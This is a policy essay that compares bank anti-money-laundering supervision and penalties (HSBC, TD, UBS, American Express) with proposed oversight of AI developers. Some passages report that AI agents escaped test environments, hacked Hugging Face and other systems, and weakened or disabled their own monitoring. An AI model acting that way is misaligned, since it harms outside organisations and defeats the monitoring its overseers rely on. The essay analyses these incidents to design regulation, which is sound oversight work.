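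But the comparison flatters AI companies, because the public record of banks consists mostly of enforcement cases and leaves out the problems that banks admit to their examiners in confidence every year. AI companies choose which of their cases to publish. The 19 cases are probably all true, but a list of real incidents can still mislead if the worst ones are missing. Rabobank's proposal to the OCC was also true, but the bank sent it in place of the reports. Some disclosures were also less voluntary than they look, because Hugging Face knew it had been attacked and could have spoken first. The October cases are better evidence of candour, since they happened inside OpenAI and had no outside victim.

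METR wants independent researchers to investigate the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the questions they would ask, including which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people, and whether a particular training run had encouraged the behaviour. California's form covers none of this. METR concedes that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early ones to establish the basic facts. In a LessWrong comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a reader objected to OpenAI's restrictive terms and called for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash. If companies will not volunteer that access, the reader wanted a law to compel it for severe incidents. That seems the right model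 for the worst cases, because a company that can define the scope of an inquiry can also exclude the next week's events.

A regulator could estimate how many incidents a developer has not disclosed by comparing the developer's list with a second one. Suppose a developer discloses 20 incidents from one year in which its agents got into other organisations' systems. The regulator separately collects reports of 10 such incidents from the organisations affected, and 8 of those are on the developer's list. If the two lists are independent, the developer disclosed about 80 percent of all such incidents, so the total is about 25 and five are missing. The true total is probably higher, because a serious break-in is more likely than a minor one to appear on both lists. Both state laws already let members of the public report incidents, but the agencies are not obliged to read those reports. Requiring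 the agencies to review any report from an organisation that an AI agent has attacked would be a cheap way to start the second list.

Incidents with no outside victim need a different check, because only the developer can see them. The law could require developers to keep a register of every such event that a reviewer considered and decided not to report, with the time, the reason and the reviewer's name. The OCC imposed a similar rule on Bank of America for decisions not to file suspicious activity reports. An outside auditor could then reread a random sample of the entries, and could also sample alerts directly from the monitoring system to find events that never reached the register. In the hypothetical case, the second sample might include the alert that the engineer closed on March 4.

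## Supervising firms before the damage is done

The law lets American bank examiners enter a bank and read its records without waiting for the bank to report a failure. At the largest banks, teams from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) work on site all year, so they should notice a failing control long before the police do. Examiners found dozens of failing controls at the American subsidiary of HSBC, a British bank, but the OCC took no enforcement action for six years.

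### Six years of findings at HSBC

Most of what the public knows about this comes from *U.S. Vulnerabilities to Money Laundering, Drugs, and Terrorist Financing*, a July 2012 report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The subcommittee used its subpoena power to obtain more than a million documents, including the OCC's own files.

In 2003 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the state's banking regulator made HSBC's American bank sign an agreement to improve its anti-money-laundering programme. The OCC became the bank's main supervisor in July 2004, when the bank switched to a national charter. In early 2006 the OCC decided that the bank had met the agreement's terms and ended the agreement.

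From 2006 to 2009, HSBC's American bank chose which wire transfers to monitor partly by the risk rating it gave the sending customer's country. It gave Mexico its lowest risk rating until 2009, although the US government had warned banks about Mexican drug money, so wires from HSBC's Mexican affiliate went almost unmonitored. In the 2012 settlement, the American bank admitted that it had failed to adequately monitor more than $670 billion of these wires and more than $9.4 billion in paper dollars that it bought from the affiliate. Traffickers had boxes made to fit the teller windows at HSBC's Mexican branches so they could push cash through faster. At least $881 million of drug money passed through the American bank.

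The bank also had too few investigators. At times four employees had to review 13,000 to 15,000 wire alerts a month. At the lower figure, each would have had to clear more than 150 alerts every working day, or about one every three minutes. In 2007 the programme's director told a board committee that the programme lacked resources, and the bank dismissed the director a month later.

OCC examiners repeatedly found problems at the bank. Between 2004 and 2010 they carried out more than 40 examinations of its anti-money-laundering work and issued at least 83 "matters requiring attention". These are confidential written criticisms that a bank's board must address, but they carry no penalty. Examiners also recommended at least two cease-and-desist orders, but more senior OCC officials rejected them.

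The OCC began a wider examination only after it learned that two law enforcement agencies were looking into money laundering through HSBC accounts, as Fox Business' *Regulator Let HSBC Woes 'Fester'* recounts. It then found 17,000 unreviewed alerts and $60 trillion in unmonitored wire transfers and account activity. It issued a cease-and-desist order in October 2010. In December 2012 HSBC paid about $1.9 billion and accepted a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file charges but drop them later if the company keeps its promises.

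### Why the OCC held back

The subcommittee blamed five habits at the OCC:

- It treated money laundering controls as a matter of consumer compliance, so weak controls hardly affected a bank's main safety rating.
- It did not cite a bank for breaking the law when one of the required parts of its programme was missing or broken.
- It examined one business unit at a time and rarely asked whether the whole programme worked.
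- It went for years without using either formal or informal enforcement.
- Its letters to the bank sometimes softened what the examiners had found.

The OCC gives each bank a confidential safety rating that affects its deposit insurance costs and whether it may buy other banks. Other federal regulators let failures to prevent money laundering lower this rating. The OCC instead counted those failures in a separate consumer rating, which also covered matters such as loan disclosures. Bank executives had less reason to worry about that rating.

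The subcommittee's point about citations matters even more because Congress had tried to prevent this kind of delay. Since 1986 federal law has said that a banking agency "shall" issue a cease-and-desist order if a bank fails to maintain the required programme, or fails to correct a problem with it that the agency has already reported. The agency must act once it makes either finding, but it decides whether to make one. The OCC avoided the duty to act by recording 83 separate matters requiring attention and never concluding that the programme as a whole had failed. An AI developer can similarly avoid filing an incident report by deciding that an event did not materially increase catastrophic risk.

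Private criticism probably works for most faults at most banks, because a bank can fix a fault faster if it doesn't have to negotiate a public order through its lawyers, and examiners learn more from staff who do not fear a penalty. But this is a poor defence of the OCC's approach here, because the bank kept receiving new criticisms year after year.

### What the OCC changed

Thomas Curry had run the OCC for less than four months when the subcommittee held its hearing. He accepted the criticism and announced changes. Anti-money-laundering failures would count towards the management part of a bank's safety rating. Examiners could cite a bank for breaking the law if a single part of its programme failed. The OCC would also look for signs that separate criticisms added up to a general failure, and review how officials in Washington decided on enforcement.

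The OCC did become quicker to issue some orders, such as its January 2013 order that JPMorgan Chase repair its monitoring. But most of TD's failures happened after these changes, under the OCC's supervision. In 2020 TD still lacked a procedure that the OCC had told it to write in 2013. If the OCC had treated an old, uncorrected criticism as grounds for an order, as the 1986 law intended, it would have issued one against TD years earlier.

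### American Express and its credit cards

On October 8, 2026, the OCC fined American Express National Bank $350 million. According to the agency's announcement, the bank failed over the past decade to identify, evaluate and report about $13 billion of suspected trade-based money laundering in time (*OCC Fines American Express National Bank $350 Million Over Anti-Money Laundering Failures*, 2026). The Federal Reserve Board (2026) acted against the parent company the same day.

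Trade-based laundering disguises criminal money as payment for goods. For example, someone might charge $80,000 to a credit card at a friend's electronics shop, which delivers nothing. The card company pays the shop, and the cardholder pays the card bill with drug money. The shop now has $80,000 that looks like ordinary sales.

American Express's risk assessment concentrated on its deposit accounts, a fairly small business, and gave too little attention to credit and charge cards, its main business. This mismatch was obvious even from outside the bank. The OCC also found too few staff with enough expertise, weak independent testing and poor training for employees and directors. According to Bureaucracy Times' *American Express Hit With $350 Million Penalty After Regulators Identify $13 Billion* (2026), the suspect activity ran from June 2014 to May 2025 and included transactions in accounts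 associated with bank insiders. The bank must hire an independent consultant to review its past decisions about suspicious activity reports. The consultant must list every report it recommended that the bank then refused to file, with the bank's reasons.

Regulators had penalized American Express before. In 2007 the Federal Reserve and FinCEN announced $65 million in penalties against two other American Express companies for BSA violations (CU Times, 2007). In July 2023 the OCC (2023) fined American Express National Bank itself $15 million, partly over records needed to show it had checked customers' identities. The 2026 case again included violations of customer identification rules, according to *OCC Fines Bank of America $750M and American Express $350M* (2026).

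Outsiders cannot yet tell whether examiners criticised American Express's card monitoring for years while their superiors held back, as happened at HSBC, or overlooked the problems as the bank did. American Express combined two banks with different federal supervisors in 2018, so the OCC may have seen only part of the card business before then. The public learned what had happened at HSBC because a Senate committee obtained the examiners' files. An AI law could require the supervisor to publish its record after a serious failure, including what its staff had found and when.

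### From first violation to penalty

The table counts from the first violation in each case to the main penalty.

| Firm | First violation | Penalty | Years | What regulators had done earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Express | June 2014 | October 2026 | 12.3 | Fine partly over identity records, July 2023 |
| TD | January 2014 | October 2024 | 10.8 | Fines over late reports, September 2013 |
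| Bank of America | January 2018 | October 2026 | 8.8 | Cease-and-desist order, December 2024 |
| UBS | January 2019 | August 2026 | 7.6 | Fine over the same software, December 2018 |
| HSBC | 2006 | December 2012 | about 6.5 | Cease-and-desist order, October 2010 |

The average is about nine years, but this overstates how long regulators left the firms alone. They were supervising the firms in every case, and some firms fixed problems well before they were penalized. UBS closed the gap in its monitoring in the second quarter of 2023, so the fault lasted a little over four years. The investigation and negotiations took up most of the remaining three years before the penalty. Bank of America was under an order for almost two years before it paid.

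In another way, the table understates the delay. FinCEN generally has six years to bring a penalty case unless the firm agrees to extend the deadline, so the period an order covers may start after the fault did. UBS's software had lacked the wire data since 2004, and TD had left most cheques and domestic transfers unscreened since about 2011. The five firms, like those in any set of enforcement cases, are also not typical.

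AI companies release models much faster than this. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, 2026, was its fourth model in seven weeks, according to "Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon" (November 2026) by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. At that pace, a developer would release four or five more models while a supervisor spent 60 days writing a letter criticising one. Even a developer that released one model every two months would release 54 in nine years.

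Many model releases are small variations on the last one, and some faults disappear when the company retires a model. A fault is more dangerous in something that stays in place while the models change, such as the program that monitors internal agents. A bank with a gap in its monitoring lets through more criminal money each month, and a penalty can still deter it and others from continuing. If an AI developer had a similar gap, the harm might come all at once, from a model much more capable than the one in use when the gap opened. For risks of that kind, the supervisor has to be able to halt an activity early, because a penalty years later can't undo the damage.

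### Who supervises AI developers

The European Commission has the broadest powers so far. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market, according to The Next Web's "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%" (August 2026). Under the AI Act, it would normally ask the provider for documents first. If those were not enough, it could test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. For these tests, it could demand access to the model through the provider's software interface, or to the source code. It could then order the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A panel of independent scientists can also warn the Commission about a model, which may prompt an evaluation.

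The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. The Next Web's "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports" (October 2026) says some lawyers argue that the law does not cover such incidents. The AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. If that argument succeeds, the Commission could inspect a model that customers use but not the tests in which its predecessor broke into another company, so it would miss some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development.

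The Commission's AI Office said in 2025 that it had more than 125 staff, but they include lawyers, economists and people who run research programmes, so fewer can test a frontier model. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and probably more testing experience than any other government body, but it tests companies' models by agreement and cannot order a company to do anything. For comparison, The New York Times reported in 2012 that about 70 OCC staff and 40 from the New York Fed worked inside JPMorgan Chase alone. But JPMorgan had about 260,000 employees, and at the same ratio an AI developer with 5,000 employees would have two examiners.

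The American states have little like an examiner. California's emergency office only collects reports, and Illinois relies on hired auditors. New York comes closest, with an AI office inside its banking regulator. None of the three states' laws sets a minimum number of staff or a schedule of inspections.

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in force, according to "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026) in Transformer, a publication about AI policy.

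| Proposal | Sponsor | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies; limits on how fast capabilities grow, if the government requires them |

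The MONITOR Act deals with delay most directly, because a model that needs approval cannot reach customers while the regulator is deciding. But a slow or cautious regulator would also hold up useful models, and the Act would do little about a company's internal use of a model if approval is needed only for release. On-site evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act, could see internal use, but most of that draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, in which time Google could release dozens of models at its autumn pace.

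### Evaluators inside the company

Regular contact with examiners seems to restrain banks' risk-taking. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) studied what happened after a federal office that supervised savings institutions moved from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983. Only 11 of the 48 people in its supervisory department moved with it. The institutions it supervised then took more risks than similar ones elsewhere, and more of them failed. The move had nothing to do with how risky the institutions were, so this is better evidence than comparing banks that regulators chose to watch closely with banks they did not.

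But examiners who work on site can still be stationed in the wrong unit. The New York Times reported that none of the roughly 110 examiners at JPMorgan in 2012 was stationed in the chief investment office, where traders were about to lose some $6 billion. In an AI company, the equivalent mistake would be to seat the evaluators with the team that writes the safety framework. They would learn more from the people who run the computing clusters and the internal agents, and from read-only access to the logs. OpenAI gave the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack a little of this access, but on its own terms.

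Resident examiners may also come to see the bank's problems as the bank sees them. At Riggs Bank in Washington, which held accounts for the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet, the OCC's lead examiner retired from the agency in 2002 and went to work for the bank. Congress responded in 2004 with a rule that, for one year after leaving the government, senior examiners may not take a job at a bank they supervised. The temptation to move to industry would be stronger in AI, where a developer can offer several times a government salary and the evaluators would be the people it wants to hire. A one-year ban looks short, though a much longer one could deter good candidates from becoming evaluators.

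The OCC's experience at Wells Fargo shows how easily a supervisor can fail to act on a warning. In 2017 the agency reviewed its own handling of the scandal over accounts that customers never requested. It found that its lead examiner had asked a senior executive about some 700 whistleblower complaints in early 2010, six years before the misconduct ended, and that the agency's files contained no sign that examiners had followed up.

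### Making findings lead to action

The OCC's examiners were good at finding faults at HSBC, so hiring more of them would not have helped much. But nothing required the OCC to decide whether to act on those faults. An AI law could require such a decision by sending any serious finding still open after, say, 30 days to an official who does not work with the company. That official would have to issue an order or sign a written explanation for not doing so. At HSBC, where examiners issued about 14 criticisms a year on average, this rule would have forced a decision within months of the OCC's arrival.

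The rule should depend on how many days a finding has been open, because that number is harder to dispute than a judgement about whether a programme has failed. Evaluators could still get round it by recording fewer findings or closing them too early, so the regulator would need someone to reread a sample of closed findings.

AI evaluators will also be less sure of their findings than HSBC's examiners were. The examiners could tell whether an alert had been read, but a strange result in a test of an agent may mean a dangerous tendency, a badly designed test or nothing at all. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for why its agents weakened their own monitoring. A supervisor that waits for certainty in such cases will wait too long. It could instead have the power to pause the affected use for a short, fixed period while the company investigates, which is a much smaller and easier step than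 blocking a model.

Having so few firms to watch makes most of this easier. Eight evaluators at each of five developers and a central testing team of 60 would total 100 people. At $500,000 each per year, including equipment and support, they would cost $50 million, or $10 million per developer. That is 2 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold in the state laws and a trivial sum for the largest ones. Evaluators could move to a different developer every two years, which would limit their attachment to any one company and partly make up for the lack of a peer group. Developers would object that evaluators could carry secrets to their rivals, but evaluators could face criminal penalties for disclosing confidential information, as bank examiners do.

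A small industry also has drawbacks. HSBC's American bank began paying supervisory fees to the OCC when it switched to a national charter, and an agency funded by such fees has a reason not to drive large banks away. AI developers can't change regulators as easily, but each is important enough to complain directly to the president or a senator. All three federal proposals would also put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote American business. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict because it both promoted nuclear reactors and regulated their safety, and Congress split it in two in 1974.

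## Setting penalties and forcing repairs

Once a supervisor decides to act on a finding, it needs a sanction that will make the firm repair the fault. The usual sanction is a fine, but UBS, TD and American Express had all paid fines under the BSA before the much larger penalties of 2024 and 2026. In the most serious cases, American regulators now also use other tools, including a limit on a bank's size.

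### When a fine deters

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker argued that people choose whether to commit a crime as they make other choices, by weighing what they expect to gain against what they expect to lose. For a firm deciding whether to pay for compliance, a fine deters if:

chance of a penalty × fine × discount for delay > savings from not complying

A firm discounts a future fine because it can invest the money until it has to pay. At a return of 8 percent a year, a fine due in nine years costs the firm about half as much as the same fine due today.

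Suppose a bank saves $20 million a year by understaffing its monitoring, and regulators have a 30 percent chance of penalising it. If the penalty would come after nine years, roughly the average in the five bank cases above, the savings are worth about $125 million today, and only a fine above $830 million would outweigh them. If regulators acted after two years, the savings would be worth about $36 million, and a fine of $140 million would be enough. Doubling the chance of a penalty would halve the fine needed in each case. An agency that cannot raise its fines can therefore deter more by finding faults sooner.

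The formula leaves out the cost of repairs, but a firm that regulators catch must also pay for the controls it skipped. TD spent $507 million on repairs to its American AML programme in its 2025 financial year, according to American Banker's *TD has completed 'majority' of US AML remediation*, and $561 million in 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026). Together, those repairs cost about a third as much as its $3.09 billion settlement.

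The formula also treats the firm as one person, but shareholders pay the fine while managers decide how much to spend on compliance. A manager who expects to leave in four years has little to fear from a penalty nine years away.

### Fines and the size of the firm

UBS's $125 million penalty was about 0.25 percent of its group's $49.6 billion annual revenue, or less than one day's revenue. Bank of America's $1.2 billion penalty was about 1 percent of its annual revenue. Using group revenue is a harsh comparison for a fault in one American brokerage, but the group's sponsorship of the repairs was part of the problem. According to Miller Chevalier's *FinCEN Imposes $125 Million Civil Penalty Against UBSFS* (2026), FinCEN is crediting $48 million that the firm owes three other regulators for the same conduct, and will waive up to $15 million more to help pay for the reviews it ordered. The four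 regulators may therefore collect as little as $110 million in total.

The state AI laws cap penalties at fixed sums. California's SB 53 sets a cap of $1 million per violation, which also applies when a large developer breaks its own framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The New York State Senate's *§ 1427. Violations* (2026) sets a cap of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and Illinois's SB 315 has the same limits. The European Union's cap can rise with a firm's turnover. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

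| Law | Maximum fine | Share of revenue at $500 million | Share of revenue at $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million | 0.2%, then 0.6% | 0.005%, then 0.015% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million | about 3% | 3% |

A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million every 26 minutes. If finishing a promised safety test would delay a model's release by a month and cost the developer $50 million, a $1 million fine would not persuade it to finish the test, even if the state were certain to catch the violation that day. The state could seek a larger total penalty by counting several violations, but SB 53 does not specify how to count them.

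Legislators chose these ceilings after considering higher ones. California cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million during drafting, according to the California Legislature analysis. New York's amendments reduced the RAISE Act's penalties from $10 million and $30 million, as Morrison Foerster describes. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have allowed fines of up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost and 30 percent for repeat violations, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model with $1 billion in computing costs, those fines could have reached $100 million and then $300 million. Computing cost is a good base for fines on models that a developer uses only internally, because those models may earn no revenue.

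Low maximum fines make some sense in a new law with untested definitions. A developer facing a $1 million fine has less reason to send every question to its lawyers, and bad publicity may hurt it more than the fine. Illinois Attorney General Kwame Raoul conceded at the signing of the state's law that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough", according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

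### A limit on growth

The OCC's *Fact Sheet* (2024) calls the breadth of its action against TD historically significant. While the order lasts, TD's two American banks may not hold more than their total assets on September 30, 2024, which *TD US to sell up to $50bn of securities* puts at $434 billion. The OCC checks the average of the latest two quarters, so one unusual quarter does not necessarily breach the limit. If TD misses the deadline in its approved repair plan, the OCC may make it cut assets by up to 7 percent, and by up to 7 percent more for each further year it is late. Three maximum cuts from $434 billion would leave about $349 billion. TD also needs the OCC's clearance to open a branch or enter a new market.

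If the banks would otherwise have grown by 5 percent a year and earned a 1 percent profit on their assets, the growth limit would cost them about $217 million in annual profit after one year and about $684 million after three. Unlike a fine, a growth limit costs the firm more each year until it completes the repairs. It also takes effect immediately, so the firm cannot discount it as it would a later penalty.

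The limit seems to have cost TD less than this, because a limit on size leaves a bank free to earn more from the assets it keeps. TD sold low-yield securities to make room for better business, and had shrunk its American assets by $48 billion, according to an American Banker headline (*TD Bank has shrunk U.S. assets by $48B since asset cap*). In early 2026 its American loans were down about 11 percent from a year earlier, but lending rose by more than 2 percent in the areas where it wants to grow (American Banker, *TD reports progress on turnaround as AML efforts press on*, 2026). By August its American profits were growing rapidly (Place, *For TD Bank, US is source of both profits and headaches*, 2026).

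### Monitors, lookbacks and whether they work

TD's guilty plea brought five years of probation, during which a new offence could return the bank to court. The Justice Department and FinCEN also required an independent monitor. Quartr's *TD Bank (TD) Status Update summary* (2026) describes the monitor as overseeing the repairs. The firm pays the monitor, but the monitor reports to the government. Monitors read files, interview staff, recommend changes and later check whether the firm has made them.

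The OCC's order requires an independent firm to conduct a lookback, and the OCC reserved the right to fine TD again over what the firm finds. An AI developer could do a cheaper lookback by running old agent logs through a better monitoring program, if it had kept the logs.

In December 2025 TD said it had completed most of its planned repairs and would spend much of 2026 auditing them. On December 3, 2026, its chief executive, Raymond Chun, said it was on course to finish them in 2027, The Canadian Press reported. The growth limit will therefore probably last at least three years. TD also said it would cut repair spending to between $350 million and $400 million next year, while its wider savings programme was beating its target by almost 90 percent. Spending should fall as projects finish, but flat budgets caused much of the trouble at TD, so the reduction deserves scrutiny. The OCC will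 have a chance to examine it, because the board must disclose before any dividend whether it expects to spend more or less on the repairs.

All of this is TD's own account, and older cases are better evidence:

- **Standard Chartered.** New York's financial regulator installed a monitor in 2012. The monitor found that the bank's software was failing to flag high-risk payments, and in 2014 the department fined the bank $300 million.
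- **HSBC.** A monitor worked at the bank for most of the five years after its 2012 settlement, and reported that progress was too slow in some areas. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2017 as agreed. In 2020 journalists using leaked bank reports found that HSBC had moved money for a Ponzi scheme during its first year or so under the agreement. A federal appeals court kept a report by the monitor secret, so outsiders cannot judge the repairs.
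- **Wells Fargo.** The Federal Reserve limited the bank's size in 2018 over the accounts that customers never requested, and lifted the limit in June 2025, when it judged that the bank had met its conditions. But in September 2024 the OCC had found new weaknesses in the bank's AML controls.

Monitors seem good at finding faults that a bank would have missed or kept quiet. Growth limits can keep a board focused on repairs for years, though mostly on the faults that the order names. Nobody knows how quickly these banks would have made repairs without either tool, because regulators use them only on the worst cases.

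### Making individuals answer

In July 2026, judges sentenced two former TD employees to prison for helping move nearly half a billion dollars through the bank (Ni, 2026, *Ex-TD Bank employees sentenced in money-laundering scheme*). Both were mid-level staff, not the executives who kept the compliance budget flat.

Penalties for more senior people are rare, and in AML cases they have fallen mainly on compliance staff. In 2014 FinCEN sought $1 million from Thomas Haider, the former chief compliance officer of the money transfer company MoneyGram. Haider settled in 2017 for $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work at money transmitters. In 2020 FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, a former risk executive at U.S. Bank, $450,000. The same year, in the Wells Fargo accounts scandal, the OCC banned the former chief executive, John Stumpf, from banking for life and collected $17.5 million from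 him. The Stumpf case is the better model because a chief executive controls budgets and bonuses. Punishing only compliance officers will also deter capable people from taking the job.

New York's Department of Financial Services requires individuals to take responsibility for compliance every year. Since 2018, each bank or money transmitter it supervises has had to certify by April 15 that its transaction monitoring meets the state's standards. Either the directors pass a resolution or a senior officer signs, after reviewing whatever evidence they need. An earlier draft of the rule mentioned criminal penalties for a false certificate, but the department dropped that wording. The rule does not apply to national banks such as TD.

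Someone who must certify compliance each year has a reason to ask hard questions before signing. But they can also collect reassuring signatures from subordinates and learn nothing. In 2022 New York's Department of Financial Services fined Robinhood's cryptocurrency business $30 million, partly because it had wrongly certified compliance, but the person who signed did not have to pay.

The RAISE Act requires no equivalent certificate, although the same department will house New York's AI office. A useful certificate would come from the chief executive and make a few claims that an auditor can test. For example, the chief executive might certify that every internal agent ran under a working monitor in the past year, and list any exceptions.

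### Firms that offend again

| Firm | Earlier fine | Later fine | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS's American brokerage | $14.5 million, 2018 | $125 million, 2026 | 9 times |
| American Express's bank | $15 million, 2023 | $350 million, 2026 | 23 times |
| TD | $37.5 million, 2013 | $3.09 billion, 2024 | 82 times |

This pattern probably makes fines look weaker than they are. Regulators watch a firm more closely after fining it, and a firm that makes its repairs never appears in a second order. American Express's earlier fine was also for a different fault, in its identity records.

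UBS is the clearest case because it broke a specific promise. Sanneh (2026), in *Fincen fines UBS $125M for money laundering recidivism*, reports FinCEN's view that the brokerage largely ignored its 2018 order. That is a little harsh, since the firm did install a new system, about 20 months late. The larger mistake was settling without a penalty for delay. If the 2018 terms had charged $5 million for each month after the promised date, UBS would have owed about $100 million by the launch, five years before FinCEN imposed nearly the same sum. The charge would have had to continue until an independent test showed that the system worked. Otherwise, UBS could have ended it by switching on software that missed many of the wires.

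People who want larger fines point to cases like these. Their opponents, including many banks, argue that the rules are so numerous and vague that higher fines only produce more paperwork. Takáts's model supports that argument when the decision involves judgement, such as whether a payment is suspicious enough to report. The argument doesn't apply to UBS, which knew its deadline, or TD, which had known for years that it was not screening domestic electronic payments. Clearer rules help firms that are unsure what to do, but regulators need larger or faster penalties for firms that know what to do and are putting it off.

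The AI laws need both small and large fines. A developer may honestly not know whether an odd event "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and a large fine for guessing wrong would lead developers to send the state many doubtful reports. But whether a developer ran a test it promised in its framework is a question of fact, so the fine for skipping one could safely be hundreds of times higher than the fine for a wrong guess.

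### Who can stop a model

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that officials may first open a formal dialogue, in which the provider can offer to reduce the risk. The Commission can make those offers binding and close the case, much as it does in competition law. If a provider refuses to withdraw a model, the penalty is again a fine of up to 3 percent of turnover. Before imposing it, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the provider, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

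The American state laws rely on fines. The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 went further. It barred developers from deploying a model that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. The earlier text, as copied in Counsel Stack's *§ 1422. Violations* (2026), also let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction, an order to do or stop something. The amended section on violations provides only for fines and rules out private lawsuits under the Act.

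Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that the proposed federal MONITOR Act, by requiring approval before release, would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Developers therefore already seem to seek some form of official approval, though no statute requires it. An informal arrangement can start quickly, but the next administration can drop it as quickly, and a developer has no clear way to appeal a decision.

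### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He based the case on two older, general laws instead of SB 53 (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). He alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that it broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its precautions. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Both remedies go well beyond SB 53's $1 million fines.

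California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. OpenAI had published 21 cases of misbehaving agents by late October. The two counts may group events differently, but the gap suggests that the public list was incomplete. In its complaint, the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation, and describes the company's subpoena responses as "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some thin, redacted documents (Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

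OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri said that since the attack OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions. Pusateri added that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so.

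Other developers have had similar incidents, so the complaint about being singled out has some merit, but it doesn't answer Bonta's main allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed signs before July that its agents had escaped their test environment. If OpenAI's staff knew and carried on, the case resembles TD's, where managers left a known gap open, but if they had no warning, it is closer to an accident. Litigation can settle this, because a court can compel OpenAI to produce internal messages that no incident report would contain.

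Litigation is also a poor substitute for rules because no law specified in advance how secure OpenAI's test environment had to be, and a judgment could take years. Boone reports that the lawsuit cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents had disabled its monitoring. Using disclosures this way could discourage developers from making them, so California could ask for smaller penalties for incidents that a developer disclosed promptly.

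### What a mistaken halt would cost

Blocking a release would worry a large developer far more than any fine in the state laws, but a mistaken block would also do far more damage than a mistaken limit on a bank's growth. If the OCC wrongly limited TD's growth for two months, the bank in the earlier example would lose about $3 million in profit. Suppose a regulator wrongly held back a new model for two months at the developer with $20 billion in revenue, and 10 percent of its customers' spending went to rivals. The developer would lose about $333 million in revenue, and the model might be out of date by its release.

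An expensive halt can still be justified if the possible harm is large enough. If the feared harm is $1 billion in damage, the threshold in SB 53, a halt that costs $333 million makes sense only if the chance of harm is above one in three. If the harm could reach $100 billion, a chance of one in 300 is enough. Regulators will rarely know these probabilities well, so they should limit the cost of a halt when the evidence is weak. A halt could expire after two weeks unless an official renews it with written reasons, and developers could have a right to a quick appeal.

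A milder form could follow TD's order, in which the OCC let the bank keep its existing customers and products but restricted what it could add. A regulator could likewise let a developer keep selling its current models but bar it from releasing a more capable one, or using one internally, until an independent tester confirms that a broken control has been fixed. The bar on internal use matters because the Hugging Face attack came from agents in a test, before any release.

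The OCC also loosens its control as TD improves. At first the bank needed clearance for every new product. Once the OCC accepts the bank's procedures for judging risk, only riskier products will need clearance. After a serious failure, an AI regulator could similarly require clearance for every new model from that developer. Once an outside tester has confirmed that the developer's own assessments are reliable, the regulator could review only models above a set level of capability. A developer that releases a model every few weeks would have a strong commercial reason to make its assessments reliable quickly.
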